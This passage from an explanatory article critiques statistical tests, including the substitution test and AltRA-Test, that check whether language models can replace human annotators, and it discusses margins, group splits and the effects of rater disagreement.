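where D_o is the observed disagreement between ratings of the same item, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance, between ratings drawn at random from the whole dataset. Alpha is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. In Leonardelli and colleagues' collection, where two ratings of the same tweet disagree about 28% of the time, alpha would be 1 − 0.284/0.5 = 0.43 if random pairs disagreed half the time. For ordered scales, researchers can count a gap between 1 and 5 as a larger disagreement than one between 1 and 2.

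The researcher first calculates alpha for the human group. Then she replaces one rater's answers with the model's, recalculates alpha, and repeats this for each rater in turn. If the model behaves like a member of the group, alpha should hardly change. To measure the uncertainty, she repeats all these calculations on several hundred random resamples of the items.

To set the margin, two separate groups of people rate the same items. The margin is a fraction, such as half, of the gap between their alphas. The test needs at least four raters and 80 items.

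He and colleagues tried it with GPT-4o mini on 100 items from each of two datasets. In MovieLens, 38 users had rated films from 1 to 5. In PolitiFact, 86 crowd workers had judged the truth of politicians' statements on a three-level scale. They used half of the people in each dataset as the group that the model joined and the other half to set the margin. As a control, they also swapped in random ratings.

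| | MovieLens | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 19 | 43 |
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha, one person replaced by the model | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha, one person replaced by random ratings | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Average margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| p-value, model | 0.004 | 0.155 |
| p-value, random ratings | 0.505 | 0.092 |

The model passed the test on MovieLens and failed it on PolitiFact. According to He and colleagues, rating films draws on shared cultural opinions, which a model can learn from its training data, while fact-checking requires knowledge and political awareness.

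The failure is poor evidence for that explanation. Swapping in the model changed alpha on PolitiFact by only 0.002, far less than the margin, and random ratings came closer to passing than the model did. A more likely cause is the margin, which averaged 0.034 over ten runs with a standard deviation of 0.030, so it was probably close to zero in some runs. When the two human groups are equally consistent, the margin disappears and even another person couldn't pass. The group of 43 raters was also too large for the test to be informative, because the effect of one swap shrinks in proportion to the number of raters, and even random ratings barely matter in a group that size.

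The p-value of 0.004 on MovieLens is also weaker evidence than it looks. The formula appears to treat each resample as new data, so a researcher could lower the p-value just by drawing more resamples, and on MovieLens the p-values tended to fall as resamples were added. The random control is better evidence that the model resembled the group, since random ratings clearly lowered alpha and the model's ratings didn't.

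### When different people rate different items

Both tests rely on tracking individual raters across many shared items, but crowd workers often rate only a few items each, and some datasets don't record who gave which rating. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) develops a non-inferiority test for such data. The team includes all three developers of the alternative annotator test.

AltRA-Test needs at least three human ratings per item but no information about who gave them:

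1. Draw a random sample of items, allowing repeats, and three human ratings of each.
2. For each item, replace one of the three ratings, picked at random, with the model's.
3. Calculate alpha with and without the replacement.
4. Repeat this a few hundred times. The model passes if alpha falls by less than the margin in at least 95% of the repetitions.

The margin is 0.1 × (1 − α), where α is the alpha of the human ratings. The model may lower alpha by up to 0.06 if the human ratings have an alpha of 0.4, but by only 0.01 if they have an alpha of 0.9.

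Omar and colleagues first tested the procedure on simulated ratings, for which they knew the correct labels. With 200 items, it accepted 98% of the models that were more accurate than the simulated raters and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. With 100 items, it accepted 88% of the more accurate models. It also outperformed the alternative annotator test and a one-sided version of the substitution test on data that all three could use.

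One real dataset allowed a similar check because its images had known correct labels. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works for questions with a correct answer, but it doesn't show much about questions of taste or offense, which have no correct labels.

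#### How often models pass

The full experiment used 300 items from each of 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. People had rated things like irony, the quality of summaries and the naturalness of synthetic speech. The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each on the kinds of data it could process.

With a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%) passed. When each model could use the best of up to five prompting methods, 95 (47%) passed. The second figure is somewhat inflated, because trying several prompts gives a model more chances to pass by luck.

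Whether a simulator passed depended more on the task than on the model. Every model passed on star ratings for restaurant reviews, but all of them failed on four datasets, including the persuasiveness of arguments and the intensity of loneliness. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing with at least one prompt on 16 of the 20 datasets.

Swapping in the model raised alpha in 49 of the 71 passes. Omar and colleagues see this as a sign that the model is a better choice than recruiting another person. That may well be true for a researcher who wants one reliable label, but a simulator that agrees with people more than they agree with each other disagrees less than a real rater would.

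#### Why people have to agree first

AltRA-Test becomes more lenient as people agree less, because the margin grows. How lenient it becomes follows from the researchers' formulas. If the model uses each label as often as people do, replacing one of three ratings changes alpha by two-thirds of the difference between two quantities: the model's agreement with people and people's agreement with each other, both corrected for chance. With enough items, a model can therefore pass if its agreement with people is above

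α − 0.15(1 − α).

| Alpha between people | Margin | Lowest agreement with which a model can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | Below zero |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.77 |

In the first row, even random labels could pass. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a random model also sometimes passed when human alpha was below 0.1, but never when it was above that. They advise using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

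That threshold excludes random models, but when agreement between people is 0.2, a model can still pass with less than half that agreement. Five of the 20 datasets, mostly comparisons of generated images, speech or video, are below the threshold. They supply 39 of the 201 combinations in the overall pass rates. If agreement between raters is only slightly above 0.2, a researcher should report the model's agreement with people next to the verdict.

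### The raters decide the result

Two groups of raters may disagree because they see the same items differently. Omar and colleagues simulated this with ten raters divided into two groups, with splits ranging from nine and one to five and five. Each group had its own correct label for every item. Some simulated models followed the larger group, some followed the smaller one, and others mixed the two.

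Models that followed the larger group usually passed, even when they made somewhat more errors than the raters. When the larger group dominated, models that followed the smaller group rarely passed, even if they made fewer errors than the raters. This difference disappeared as the groups approached equal size. A model can therefore pass without representing the minority at all, and representing it faithfully can cause a model to fail.

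Suppose 80% of raters belong to one group and 20% to another, and the two groups disagree about a tweet. Two raters drawn at random agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. A model that follows the larger group agrees with a random rater 80% of the time, and one that follows the smaller group agrees 20% of the time. The first model therefore looks better than a typical rater and the second looks much worse, although each represents its own group perfectly.

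The same thing happens in any test that scores a model by its agreement with the pool of raters. In the alternative annotator test, the easiest rater to beat is the one who disagrees most often with the others. Ana may have been careless with the tweets, or she may be the only one of the three who belongs to the group the tweets insult. The test gives the same result in both cases. Calderon and colleagues recognize this problem in rating offensive language and suggest giving more weight to sensitive raters or those from minorities. The result then depends on whose ratings the researcher decides to count more.

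In the same way, ratings from a recruitment platform whose users are mostly tolerant will favor tolerant models, however many ratings the researcher collects.

#### Testing each group separately

A researcher who knows which group each rater belongs to can run AltRA-Test within each group. Omar and colleagues did this for chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety, using 13 overlapping groups based on age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when all the raters were pooled. Only Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model, also passed in every group. The other three failed among the 22 Latino raters, and one of them failed in two other groups.

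The researchers conclude that testing each group separately exposes a misalignment that pooling the raters hides. They may be right, but the evidence is weak because all the failures were narrow. The Latino raters also had the highest alpha, 0.25, and a higher alpha makes the test stricter. In eight of the 13 groups, alpha was below the recommended minimum of 0.2, so passing the test there doesn't show that a model represents the group well.

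Group tests also require about 100 items, each rated by at least three people from each group. With 13 groups, even a good model has a fair chance of failing the test for at least one of them.

### Shared errors and missing spread

If the raters and the model all take a sarcastic tweet literally, the model's wrong answer is scored as correct because it matches theirs. No comparison with the same raters can reveal the error. The researcher would need outside evidence, such as the author's account of what the tweet meant.

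The three tests also use only one answer from the model for each item, so they don't measure how its answers would vary if the researcher asked again. If 60% of people call the Fox News tweet "not offensive" and 40% call it offensive, a model that always answers "not offensive" agrees with them more often than one that gives each answer as often as people do. A non-inferiority test can pass both models, even though the one with the higher agreement score shows none of the disagreement among people.

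An equivalence test can reject the first model, but it needs far more data. Omar and colleagues simulated an equivalence version of AltRA-Test with models exactly as accurate as the raters. Only 36% of these models passed with 200 items, and 52% with 300.

Even equivalence wouldn't show that the model disagrees with human raters on the items where they disagree with each other. A model that gives the majority answer but makes a suitable number of random errors across all items can produce the same alpha as people. Anyone who wants realistic label distributions has to compare the distributions directly. Omar and colleagues leave such a test to future work.

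Finally, in all three tests the model replaces one rater at a time, while a researcher who wants to save money will usually replace all the raters. Suppose three people each label 80% of items correctly and make their mistakes independently. Their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. A model that is right 85% of the time is more accurate than any one of them and should pass, given enough items. But if it replaces all three, accuracy falls from about 90% to 85%. Running the model three times will hardly help if it repeats the same mistakes.
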